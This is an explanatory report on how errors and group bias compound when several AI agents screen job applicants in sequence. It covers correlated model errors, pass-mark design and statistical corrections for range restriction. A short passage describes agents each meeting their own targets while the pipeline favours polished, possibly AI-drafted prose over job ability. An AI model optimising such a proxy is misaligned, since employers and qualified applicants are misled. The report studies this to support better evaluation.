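# How Error and Bias Compound in Multi-Stage AI Screening, and How to Evaluate the Whole Pipeline

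## What a screening pipeline is and what an evaluation of one must establish

A screening pipeline is a series of decisions that narrows a large pool of applicants to the few an organisation selects. Each decision point, or stage, advances some applicants and rejects the rest. Only the survivors, the applicants who have passed every earlier stage, reach the next one. Employers hire this way. Child-protection agencies use a similar process to choose which reports to investigate, and journals use one to choose which manuscripts to publish.

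Schumann, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *We Need Fairness and Explainability in Algorithmic Hiring*, described hiring as a sequence of stages in which *n* applicants enter, the first stage keeps K₁ of them, the second keeps K₂ of those, and so on until the employer has its hires. They criticized research on algorithmic fairness for mostly studying single decision points. That is still largely true of work on language models. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026), a study of screening by two agents with separate roles, describes earlier research as mostly treating screening as a single call to a model given both the résumé and the job description. Evaluators therefore have good methods for testing one model but fewer for testing a chain of them.

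### The stages of a hiring pipeline, and which ones AI runs

A typical pipeline starts with sourcing, the search for people who might suit a vacancy, though the order of stages varies between employers and some merge them. In an example from Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026), a recruiter gives an AI tool a brief, gets back a suggested shortlist, and may have the tool draft the outreach messages. Anyone the search misses is excluded before applying and will probably never know it.

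In the next stage, the résumé screen, software extracts facts from each résumé and compares them with the job's requirements, by keyword matching in older products and with a language model in newer ones. These filters can keep an application from ever reaching a human (Axios, 2026). Many employers then set an assessment, such as a coding task, a psychometric test or a game that software scores.

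AI has moved fastest in interviews. Some systems score interview transcripts, and others conduct the interview themselves. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The trial is a much weaker test of AI screening than it might seem, because the agent collected information and rejected nobody.

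After the interview, or sometimes before it, a system ranks the remaining candidates and someone shortlists the top few. A person usually makes the final choice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) coded 40 representative works on recruitment AI, and none established that an automated system could safely make the final employment decision.

But most rejections happen in the early stages, before the final choice. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, found that 97% of applications never reach a conversation, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that they tended to automate these early stages, before any direct human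 contact. The main conclusion of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is that many employers who automate are likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered to talk, so we can't infer from this how common the practice is, but it does mean that "a human makes the final decision" can be true of a pipeline in which software made nearly all the rejections.

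Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring are all over the place, mainly because the surveys ask different people about different things:

- SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, surveyed its panel in December 2025. AI was in use for recruiting at 27% of organisations. Among those with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources.
- About eight in ten hiring managers in a 2026 survey by Resume Genius said they use AI, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Only 19% said it screens out some candidates by rules that humans set, and 6% that it can advance or reject people with limited human review.
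- Greenhouse's November 2026 poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries put the use of structured AI interviews at 52%. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, its survey of 2,950 active job seekers, the share who had met one was up 13 points in six months.
- A May 2026 press release on Business Wire points the other way. Audits of application flows for frontline jobs found no AI voice screening agent in 99% of them and no assessment in 89%.

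The audits covered only the application step, so they would miss a later AI interview. But they record what auditors saw, whereas Greenhouse sells the kind of product it was asking about. The SHRM figure is probably the best guide to employers in general, though it is a year old and the field moves quickly. Large employers also receive far more applications each, so an applicant's chance of meeting an AI screen is likely higher than the share of employers who use one. None of these figures shows how many employers run several agents in a row.

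Zhao and Wei reserve the word "agent" for a system that keeps track of a case, uses tools such as web search, and chooses its next step based on what it finds. By that standard, a fixed chain of models that each do one job contains no agents. Most vendors and many researchers use the word more loosely, for any AI component with its own role in the chain. The looser sense is the useful one here because errors pass down a fixed chain just as easily.

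### Hurdles and compensatory scoring

An employer can combine several judgments of the same applicant in two basic ways. With hurdles, each stage has its own pass mark, and the applicant must meet every one. If *s* is the applicant's score at a stage and *c* is the pass mark, passing three stages requires s₁ ≥ c₁, s₂ ≥ c₂ and s₃ ≥ c₃. In a compensatory design, a strong score can offset a weak one, because the employer multiplies each score by a weight *w*, adds the results and applies one pass mark *C* to the total: w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ ≥ C.

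The choice between setting a hurdle at each stage and adding up the scores can reverse who gets the job. Suppose one applicant would score 4 out of 10 on the résumé, 9 on a work test and 9 in the interview, and another would score 6 on all three. If each stage requires at least 5, the first applicant is rejected at the résumé screen, before the work test and interview. If the scores are added with equal weights, the same applicant wins by 22 to 18.

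Hurdles are popular because they are cheap. The employer pays to interview only the applicants who passed the earlier stages, while a compensatory design needs every measurement on every applicant. (AI interviews weaken this reason, since interviewing everyone no longer takes much recruiter time.) The drawback is that a wrong rejection is final. A later stage may catch an applicant who was wrongly advanced, but it cannot bring back one who was wrongly rejected. Zhao and Wei make this point about search, where even a perfect ranking model cannot recover a qualified candidate who never made it into the pool. They also warn against treating missing information as a negative. An applicant may have a work permit without listing it on a résumé, so a hurdle that treats the omission as a failure will reject people who have one.

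Many real systems mix the two designs. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov, 2025) describes a multi-agent system tested on 64 real applicants for a software engineering job. It combines a technical score, a culture-fit score and penalties for risks into one ranking, and sends the top ten to a recruiter. The scoring is compensatory, and the top-ten cutoff is a hurdle. The system prefers video answers, but about four in five candidates never send one, so it accepts text and deducts a little from the score. Making video a requirement would have rejected most of the pool for a reason that has little to do with writing software.

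### What there is to measure

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who advance, either at one stage or over the whole pipeline. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 100 of 400 women and 200 of 600 men advance, the rates are 25% and 33.3%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of hiring through Barcelona's public employment agency, treats 0.8 as a benchmark rather than a legal verdict and reports significance tests and sample sizes with the ratios. Both choices seem right, since a ratio based on a few dozen people can cross 0.8 by chance.

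Selection rates measure how many people get through a screen, not whether those people can do the work. To assess that, an evaluator needs validity, the correlation between screening scores and later job performance. Evaluators often substitute agreement with a recruiter, which is different but much easier to measure. Filatova and colleagues, for example, used an experienced recruiter's decisions as their reference. Their system took 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with the recruiter's 3.33, which is a real saving if the recruiter was right about who was qualified. The comparison did not include anyone's later job performance. Zhao and Wei add that clicks, interviews, offers and hires each measure something different, and that passing one stage is not the same as being suitable.

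A per-stage audit checks accuracy or group pass rates at a single stage. An end-to-end evaluation follows applicants from application through final selection and includes the later outcomes of those selected. Per-stage audits are more common, partly because a vendor can do one alone and partly because rules such as New York City's bias-audit law cover the automated tool but not the process around it.

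End-to-end evaluation is hard even for someone who sets out to do it. Galdón-Clavell audited a seven-stage pipeline using about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. An agency analyst turned the employer's request into search terms, a commercial platform returned profiles, the analyst picked a shortlist, and the employer interviewed and hired. The audit is wider in scope than almost any other available, but the agency kept no record of the people the platform's search had left out. It also did not systematically collect data on what happened after the shortlist, so the audit could not establish how the hires worked out.

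### Pipeline-level misalignment

Pipeline-level misalignment occurs when each stage meets its own target but the pipeline as a whole does not select the people its operator intends.

Suppose an employer wants to hire people who will do the job well, and uses one AI agent to screen résumés and another to interview. The employer tunes the résumé agent to forward people the interview agent will accept. If the interview agent gives high marks for fluent, polished answers, the résumé agent can get more of its picks accepted by forwarding more people with polished prose, including people whose prose came from a chatbot. One auditor finds that the interview agent accepts nine in ten of the résumé agent's picks, and another finds that the interview agent scores similar answers consistently. Both agents pass their audits, but the employer hires people who talk well and may not do the job well.

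The elements of this story are realistic. Zhao and Wei warn that an AI interview can reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey by the software company BambooHR in which 36% of human-resources professionals said they had seen AI favour résumés and cover letters that the same model had drafted. The survey collected impressions, not measurements, so it shows only that the problem is familiar to people in the field.

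Misalignment doesn't need a badly chosen reward, though. Ordinary errors, each small enough to pass an audit, can produce it too.

### A running example

An employer receives 1,000 applications. Of the applicants, 200 are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well, and 800 are not. Three agents screen them in sequence, and an applicant must pass each one to reach the next. The first screens résumés, the second scores an assessment and the third conducts interviews. Before using the agents, the employer tests each one alone on all 1,000 applicants. Each passes 90% of the qualified applicants (180 of 200) and 30% of the unqualified ones (240 of 800).

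The example assumes that somebody knows who the 200 qualified people are and that the third agent was tested on everyone. An employer would likely have less information, since in practice the third agent would see only the people the first two had passed. Even with this information, the three test results do not determine how many of the 200 pass all three agents, because that also depends on whether the agents reject the same qualified people or different ones.

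### The questions an evaluator has to answer

Evaluators have to map the pipeline as it actually runs before calculating anything. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from safety engineering that starts with such a map. Analysts and staff set out the steps, the people and software involved, and the information that moves between them. They then look for points where unfairness could enter and trace how it would spread. In Barcelona, the map would have to include the analyst's choice of search terms, which no model audit would cover and the agency did not document.

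With the map in hand, the evaluator has eight questions to work through:

1. How many of the qualified applicants does the whole chain select, and how many unqualified ones come through with them?
2. How accurate is each stage, given that the employer sees job performance only for the people it hired?
3. How large are the gaps between groups at each stage, and what do they amount to by the end?
4. What is the right thing to count: a stage, a job, an employer or the final result? The same records can give different impact ratios, and legal duties may turn on the choice.
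5. When a stage shows a group gap, did that stage create it, or did the gap come from earlier decisions and the material they produced?
6. What does each agent pass to the next, whether a score, a summary or a stated reason, and how much does that change the next decision?
7. What happens when the evaluator runs the whole pipeline as a test, from application to outcome?
8. Which part of the pipeline should the operator change? The stage with the worst figures can be the wrong place to start if its trouble comes from what it receives.

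## Calculating the error rate of the whole chain

The overall pass rate of a chain is the product of its stages' pass rates, provided that the evaluator measures each rate on the survivors who reached that stage. For three stages:

P(pass all) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2 | passed 1) × P(pass 3 | passed 1 and 2)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds without any assumption about the agents, because the intermediate counts cancel. If 420 of 1,000 applicants pass the first stage, 234 of those 420 pass the second and 167 of those 234 pass the third, the product of the three pass rates is 167/1,000, whatever the reasons for each rejection. The rule also holds for any subset of applicants whom the evaluator can follow from start to finish, such as the qualified ones.

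Per-stage audits often don't supply these rates. A vendor who tests an agent alone will probably use a general pool of applicants, including people whom an earlier stage would have rejected. In the running example, each agent tested this way passes 420 of the 1,000 applicants (180 qualified and 240 unqualified), or 42%. Cubing 42% gives a prediction of 74 people passing all three agents, but if the agents' errors are independent, about 167 will pass. The first agent removes most of the unqualified applicants, so the second sees a better pool and passes 56% of it, and the third passes 72%.

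Doing the calculation separately for qualified and unqualified applicants removes that mistake, but it still assumes that errors are independent given true quality. Among qualified applicants, this means that a rejection by one agent doesn't make a rejection by another more or less likely. The same must hold for passes among unqualified applicants.

### The running example, solved

The table gives the result for three chains in which each agent, tested alone, passes 90% of qualified applicants and 30% of unqualified ones.

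| Agents' errors | Qualified people selected (of 200) | Unqualified people selected (of 800) | Qualified share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 146 | 22 | 87% |
| Two agents identical, one independent | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| All identical | 180 | 240 | 43% |

With independent errors, the chain keeps 200 × 0.9³ of the qualified applicants and 800 × 0.3³ of the unqualified ones. With identical errors, all three agents reject the same 20 qualified people and pass the same 240 unqualified people, so the second and third agents change nothing. The middle row could describe an employer who buys two products that turn out to run on the same underlying model. Those two products act as one agent, so the exponents drop from 3 to 2.

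An employer who had only the three audit reports could not tell these chains apart, although one selects mostly qualified people and another mostly unqualified ones. More extreme results are also possible. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a classical result, the Fréchet bounds, to find the smallest and largest possible overlap between two models' errors. The same reasoning works for three models. If the agents each reject a different 20 qualified people, only 140 qualified people remain, and it is possible that no unqualified person gets past all three agents. The audit results are therefore compatible with anything from 140 to 180 qualified people and from 0 to 240 unqualified ones, so the qualified share could be anywhere from 37% to 100%.

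Because any agent can reject an applicant, wrongful rejections add up along the chain, while later agents can catch wrongful passes. With independent errors, the share of qualified people lost rises from 10% after one agent to 27% after three, and the share of unqualified people still in the running falls from 30% to under 3%. Correlated errors weaken both effects, so correlation can help as well as harm. Compared with independent agents, identical ones save 34 qualified applicants but let in 218 more unqualified ones. That's a poor trade for most jobs, and the employer still has to pay for all three agents.

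### Screens in series and in parallel

The economic theory behind this goes back to *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), which argued that how an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how their individual errors combine. The paper compared two ways of screening projects. In a hierarchy, a second bureau reviews only the projects that the first has accepted, so a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, so one approval is enough. If a single screen accepts a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*).

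The difference between the two is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the probability that the two screens disagree. The choice between the designs therefore depends on how to treat applicants who pass one screen and fail the other. In the running example, two independent agents would disagree about 36 qualified applicants and 336 unqualified ones. Passing all of them would be worthwhile only if a good hire gained the employer more than nine times what a bad hire cost. With these error rates and this pool, a chain of vetoes is therefore easy to defend. If the agents instead rejected 30% of the qualified applicants and passed 10% of the unqualified, they would disagree about 84 and 144, and the decision would be much closer.

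Sah and Stiglitz also let each bureau choose how strict to be. The best pass mark was lower in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy, because each bureau in a hierarchy knows that another will check the same project. By the same logic, an agent that a vendor has tuned to work alone will be too strict for its place in a chain.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that Sah and Stiglitz treat errors as independent from one screen to the next, and instead proposes a model in which each evaluator has a lasting bias plus new random noise in every judgment. An evaluator who works at two stages has the same bias at both but different noise. This describes one language model used twice more realistically than the "identical" row in the table, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. Using one model twice still gives much less protection than the "independent"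 row suggests.

### Working backwards from a target for the whole

Engineers who build chains of classifiers usually work backward from what the whole chain must achieve to what each stage has to do. The standard example is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001). It examined every small window of a photograph with a cascade of up to 38 classifiers, any of which could reject the window for good. Viola and Jones set a maximum share of faces each stage could lose and a minimum share of non-faces it had to remove, then added stages until the whole cascade met its target.

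The journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), gives the arithmetic. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces will together keep about 90%, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Even if each stage lets through 30% of the non-faces it sees, the ten together let through only about six in a million.

These rates apply only to cases that passed the earlier stages, and Viola and Jones measured them on those cases. They tested each new stage as part of the cascade built so far and lowered its threshold until the cascade kept enough faces. They then trained the next stage on non-faces that all the earlier stages had wrongly passed. These were harder to reject than typical non-faces, so later stages had higher false positive rates for the same share of faces kept. Similarly, unqualified applicants who reach an interview agent have already passed a résumé screen and an assessment, so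 testing the agent on the general applicant pool will tend to overstate how well it rejects them.

To apply this to the running example, suppose the employer wants to keep 90% of the qualified applicants and let through no more than 20 of the 800 unqualified ones, or 2.5%. If the three stages share the burden equally, each target is the cube root of the overall one:

- Each agent must pass at least 96.5% of the qualified people who reach it, because 0.965³ ≈ 0.90.
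- Each agent must pass at most 29% of the unqualified people who reach it, because 0.29³ ≈ 0.025.

With independent errors, the existing agents would come close to the target for unqualified applicants, at 30%. But each agent rejects 10% of qualified applicants, almost three times the 3.5% that the target allows. A 90% pass rate looks respectable in an audit of one agent, but three such agents in a row can't keep 90% of qualified applicants unless they nearly always reject the same people.

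The stages don't have to share the losses equally. If the résumé agent may lose only 1% of the qualified applicants, the other two can lose about 4.7% each. A résumé holds less information than a work test or an interview, so it seems sensible to let that agent reject only the clear cases. Viola and Jones took a similar approach to face detection. Their first classifier used only two features, kept close to 100% of faces and removed about half of everything else.

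This is harder in hiring for two reasons. Viola and Jones knew the right answer even for the windows they rejected, because people can mark the faces in a photograph, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Also, adding stages until the error rates meet their targets works only if each new stage catches mistakes that the earlier ones missed.

### Language models tend to make the same mistakes

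The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, in which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on three datasets. Two were public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042. For the third dataset, they had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

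When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture.

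The 60% does not apply to the calculations above, because a pass/reject screen has only one possible wrong answer per applicant, so two agents that both err always agree. The error rate of a chain depends instead on how often the agents err on the same applicants. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines joint failure as the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is, and error agreement as the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Only joint failure is informative for a pass/reject screen, since error agreement is always 100%.

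The résumé data are closer to what an evaluator needs. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairings by hand, subtracted the human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. It was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, which is within the margin of error, so buying the second agent from another vendor may not help much. However, 0.65 probably overstates the shared error, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings, and any mistake in it looks like an error that both models made.

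Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm had the same vacancy, ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poor fits for the job, since this measure doesn't account for qualifications.

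That simulation covers firms screening applicants in parallel, where an applicant needs only one yes. In a chain, the applicant needs a yes from every agent, so shared errors reduce the number of qualified people rejected overall, the opposite of their effect across parallel firms. We can therefore infer little about a single employer's pipeline from the 20% figure, although similarity between models matters in both cases.

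In a follow-up, *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined where the similarity comes from. They tested ten open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a raw model to follow instructions. Each model chose between two synthetic candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that candidate less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of systemically excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model's result were an independent coin toss, the share would be about 1%.

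Most of that increase seems to come from models agreeing about skills and experience, which employers would want if the models are right. Bone and colleagues had no record of who would have done the job well, so they could measure whether models made the same decisions but not whether those decisions were correct. They also found a smaller rise in shared demographic bias, mainly against older applicants.

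Newer models still appear to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses in cases with known answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six leading models tested, errors were about as correlated for pairs from different providers (0.42) as for pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for case difficulty barely changed the average correlation on that dataset.

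Hossain and colleagues did find nearly independent errors (0.07) when a leading model was paired with a small open one. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. That may be tolerable in a vote, where better judges can outvote a weak one, but in a chain the weak agent can reject a candidate on its own, and it would reject many qualified people.

Gorbett and colleagues found a related problem when they paired open models to judge whether claims were true, using readouts of the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of readout, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family. The share also depended on each model's own error rate,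 which varied a lot between pairs.

Little of this evidence involves screening applicants, and none of it comes from agents working in a real chain. Still, zero looks like a bad default for the correlation. I expect it to be nearer 0.5 than 0 for two strong general-purpose models, and an evaluator should measure it for the agents in use.

### Measuring the overlap between two agents

The measurement needs a set of qualified and unqualified applicants for whom the correct decisions are known. Both agents must judge every applicant, even those the other would have rejected. The evaluator should hide the first agent's score and comments from the second. Otherwise, the test can't separate errors the agents share because they judge similarly from errors the second agent picks up by reading the first agent's output.

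For each case, the evaluator records 1 if the agent was wrong and 0 if it was right, then counts how often both were wrong. If the agents' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and they are both wrong in a share *p*₁₂ of cases, the correlation between their errors is:

φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ones and zeros, usually called phi. It's best to calculate it separately for qualified and unqualified cases, because shared wrongful rejections and shared wrongful passes do different things to the chain. Suppose that a test of two agents from the running example came out like this:

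| | Qualified cases (200) | Unqualified cases (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each agent | 20 wrongful rejections | 240 wrongful passes |
| Shared errors expected if independent | 2 | 72 |
| Shared errors found | 11 | 156 |
| φ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the 240 unqualified people who get past the first agent, the second passes 156, or 65%. When tested alone, it passed 30% of unqualified people. It also passes 171 of the 180 qualified people who remain, or 95%, so it rejects a smaller share of qualified people than it did in its audit. After both stages, 52% of the remaining applicants are qualified. Calculating this figure from the two audits, assuming the agents' errors were independent, would have given 69%.

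When two agents have different error rates, φ can't reach 1, so a φ of 0.5 can mean more than a moderate overlap in their errors. Gorbett and colleagues recommend dividing φ by the highest value that the error rates allow. If one agent errs on 10% of cases and the other on 30%, that maximum is about 0.51. A φ of 0.5 would then mean that the less accurate agent also errs on almost every case the more accurate one gets wrong.

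With three or more agents, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to work out how many people pass all of them, so the evaluator should count those people directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on 1,000 language-reasoning questions and found 51 that every model got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

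Two agents can fail on the same thin résumé because it is hard to judge, even if they have little else in common. Kohli checked for this by sorting questions into difficulty levels, then shuffling each model's errors within each level. Shuffling keeps the error rates and the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the models' errors. The average correlation was 0.39 in the real data and 0.06 after shuffling, so difficulty, at least as Kohli measured it, explained little of the correlation. The cause doesn't affect the calculation of the chain's error rate, but it matters when an employer considers replacing an agent, because the new one may fail on the same hard cases.

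Arbuzov suggests scoring the same case several times with the same agent to separate the agent's random variation from its consistent bias. If an agent often reverses its own decisions, a low correlation with another agent may only mean that both are noisy.

The number of shared errors will often be small, especially for qualified applicants, so the estimate needs an interval around it. Hossain and colleagues calculated one by resampling their cases 2,000 times. Even with 400 cases, the interval around their estimate of 0.56 ran from 0.42 to 0.68. An employer with 50 known cases and an accurate agent might see only a handful of errors, too few to learn much about whether two agents share them.

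## Judging a stage's accuracy when only survivors are observed

Few employers have a set of applicants for whom they know the correct decisions, and most have performance reviews only for the people they hired. An evaluator might correlate a résumé agent's scores with those reviews to check whether the scores predict job performance. The correlation will usually be too low, sometimes by half, because everyone with a review got past the agent.

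### How selection hides a useful score

The cause is range restriction. Survivors' scores lie closer together than applicants' scores, and a narrower spread usually lowers their correlation with anything else.

Suppose an agent's résumé scores would have a validity (correlation with job performance) of 0.50 if the employer hired everyone. Squaring that correlation shows that the scores account for 25% of the variance in performance. The other 75% comes from things the scores don't capture.

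The employer then keeps the top 20%. If the scores follow a bell curve, their variance among survivors is about 22% of their variance among all applicants. (The ratio is 1 + *cm* − *m*², where *c* is the pass mark and *m* is the survivors' average score, both in standard deviations above the applicants' average. Here *c* is 0.84 and *m* is 1.40.) The part of the performance variance that the scores account for therefore shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.055, while the rest stays at 0.75. The scores now account for 0.055 out of 0.805, or about 7%, so their correlation with performance among survivors is the square root of that, about 0.26.

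So a validity of 0.50 appears as 0.26, although the agent's accuracy hasn't changed. An auditor could easily conclude that a useful first stage is worthless. The observed validity falls as the stage gets stricter. With the same scores, it would be 0.33 if the employer kept the top half and 0.21 if it kept the top 5%.

The standard correction is Thorndike Case 2, after the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike. It applies to direct selection, where the score under test was the only basis for the decision. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives it as:

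R = r(S/s) / √[1 − r² + r²(S²/s²)]

Here R and r are the correlations among all applicants and among survivors, and S and s are the standard deviations of the scores in those two groups. In the example, S/s is 2.14, and an r of 0.26 recovers an R of 0.50. Swapping R with r and S with s reverses the formula, so an evaluator can also predict how low a good score's correlation will be among survivors.

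The correction can't make up for a small sample. With 50 hires, the 95% interval around 0.26 runs from about −0.02 to 0.50. Putting both ends through the formula gives −0.04 to 0.78, so the agent could be useless or extraordinarily good.

Performance reviews are also noisy, which lowers the correlation further. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, advise dividing r by the square root of the reviews' reliability. Reliability here means the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people, and the paper cites averages of 0.46 for managerial jobs and 0.61 for others. This step comes before the range correction because reliability is usually also measured on employees. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.26, and the range correction then raises it to 0.50.

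### A later score, judged among survivors of an earlier one

Suppose a second agent scores an assessment taken only by the top 20% from the résumé screen. Nobody has selected on the assessment score yet, but its spread has still narrowed if it correlates with the résumé score. Thorndike Case 3 covers this situation. With 1 for the earlier score, 2 for the later score and 3 for job performance, the formula is:

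R₂₃ = [r₂₃ + r₁₂r₁₃(k − 1)] / √{[1 + r₁₂²(k − 1)] × [1 + r₁₃²(k − 1)]}

R₂₃ is the later score's validity among all applicants. The lower-case terms are correlations among survivors: r₂₃ between the later score and performance, r₁₂ between the two scores, and r₁₃ between the earlier score and performance. The ratio k is the variance of the earlier score among all applicants divided by its variance among survivors, here about 4.6. With the capital and lower-case correlations swapped and k replaced by 1/k, the formula predicts what an auditor will see.

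The table shows the results when the first stage keeps the top 20%.

| Score under audit | Correlation with the first-stage score | Validity of the first-stage score | Validity of the audited score, all applicants | Apparent validity among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first-stage score itself | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| A different kind of score | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A near copy of the first | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

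The middle row can mislead an auditor who compares the two stages. The second score's validity drops only from 0.50 to 0.41, while the first score's drops from 0.40 to 0.20. The second agent then looks twice as good as the first, though the real difference is modest. An employer might respond by loosening or dropping the résumé screen.

An auditor who sees 0.27 for the near copy may make a different mistake and conclude that the second agent is a poor judge of applicants, when it would do just as well as the first if the two swapped places. The low figure is still a good reason to question using both. Once the first score is known, the second has a correlation of only about 0.13 with the part of performance that the first doesn't predict.

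Whether to correct for the first stage therefore depends on the decision. An operator who wants to know how well the second agent sorts the people who reach it should not correct for the first stage, because those people are the right pool. An operator who might move the agent to the front of the chain should correct for it, because that decision depends on the agent's validity among all applicants. In both cases, the reviews cover only people who also passed the second agent, so the operator still needs to correct for that agent's own cut.

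Choosing the formula is harder in most hiring than in this example. Le and Schmidt (2006) note that direct selection is rare, because employers usually select on something other than the score being studied. Case 3 can correct for this only if someone recorded what the employer selected on, which nobody did if recruiters relied partly on impressions. A newer method, Case 4, needs only the ratio between the audited score's spread among survivors and its spread among all applicants, but it requires further assumptions.

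Range restriction is easier to correct if software forwards the top 20% by score and considers nothing else, because selection at that stage is direct and the log holds every applicant's score. But hires have usually passed several such screens. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) warn in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that the traditional corrections assume a compensatory design and don't directly fit a series of hurdles. Applying Case 2 once to the final hires is therefore not enough. An evaluator with complete logs can instead work backwards one stage at a time, or treat the unobserved scores and outcomes as missing data and estimate them all together.

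Both formulas also extrapolate from people above the pass mark to people below it. The familiar correction assumes that selection was on the test alone and that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter at every score, according to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. Résumé scores could easily break the second assumption. For example, a higher score might mean a better worker up to the middle of the range, but only a more polished résumé above that. The survivors would then show a nearly flat line, and the corrected validity would still be too low. *Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions*, a critique of such corrections, says unequal scatter can make the corrected validity too high or too low.

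Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, objected to corrections that had raised some validities of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, from 0.25 to 0.50. They considered such results untrustworthy until someone tests the assumptions behind them. Those assumptions are hard to test when the records contain no one below the pass mark. It seems best to report both the corrected and uncorrected figures. An evaluator with the raw data can also report the slope, which is how much performance rises per point of score. Oh and colleagues point out that direct selection doesn't distort the slope.

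### Opposed strengths and disagreeing raters

Selection can also create correlations that don't exist among applicants. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants write well, half code well, and the two skills are unrelated, so 250 people have both skills and 250 have neither. A screen rejects only the people with neither. Among the 750 survivors, half of the good coders write well, but all of the poor coders do, because the screen removed the ones who didn't. The two skills now have a correlation of −0.5, compared with zero among all applicants.

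This is Berkson's paradox, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in hospital patients in 1946. It arises here because the screen lets one strength make up for the lack of another. If each score had its own pass mark, two unrelated scores would stay unrelated among survivors. The risk is therefore greatest after a compensatory stage, such as a language model that reads a whole application and gives one overall score.

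The paradox can make a valid score look useless. Suppose an employer adds an interview score with a validity of 0.55 to an unrelated work-test score with a validity of 0.30, and hires the top 20% on the equally weighted total. Among the hires, the Case 3 formula gives an apparent validity of 0.33 for the interview and −0.05 for the work test. Hires with low test scores tend to have had excellent interviews, which hides the test's contribution. An auditor who looked at one score at a time would probably recommend dropping the work test. Regressing performance on both scores avoids the error, as long as the employer kept both.

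Agreement between raters also falls when the pool is narrowed. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee examined this in *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (2021), using reviews of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and the American Institute of Biological Sciences. An earlier study had found essentially no agreement among reviewers of high-quality applications, which made peer review look arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues found an interrater reliability above 0.6 over the full range of applications, where 0 means that ratings share no information about which applications are better. When they looked only at the best applications, the estimate could easily drop to zero.

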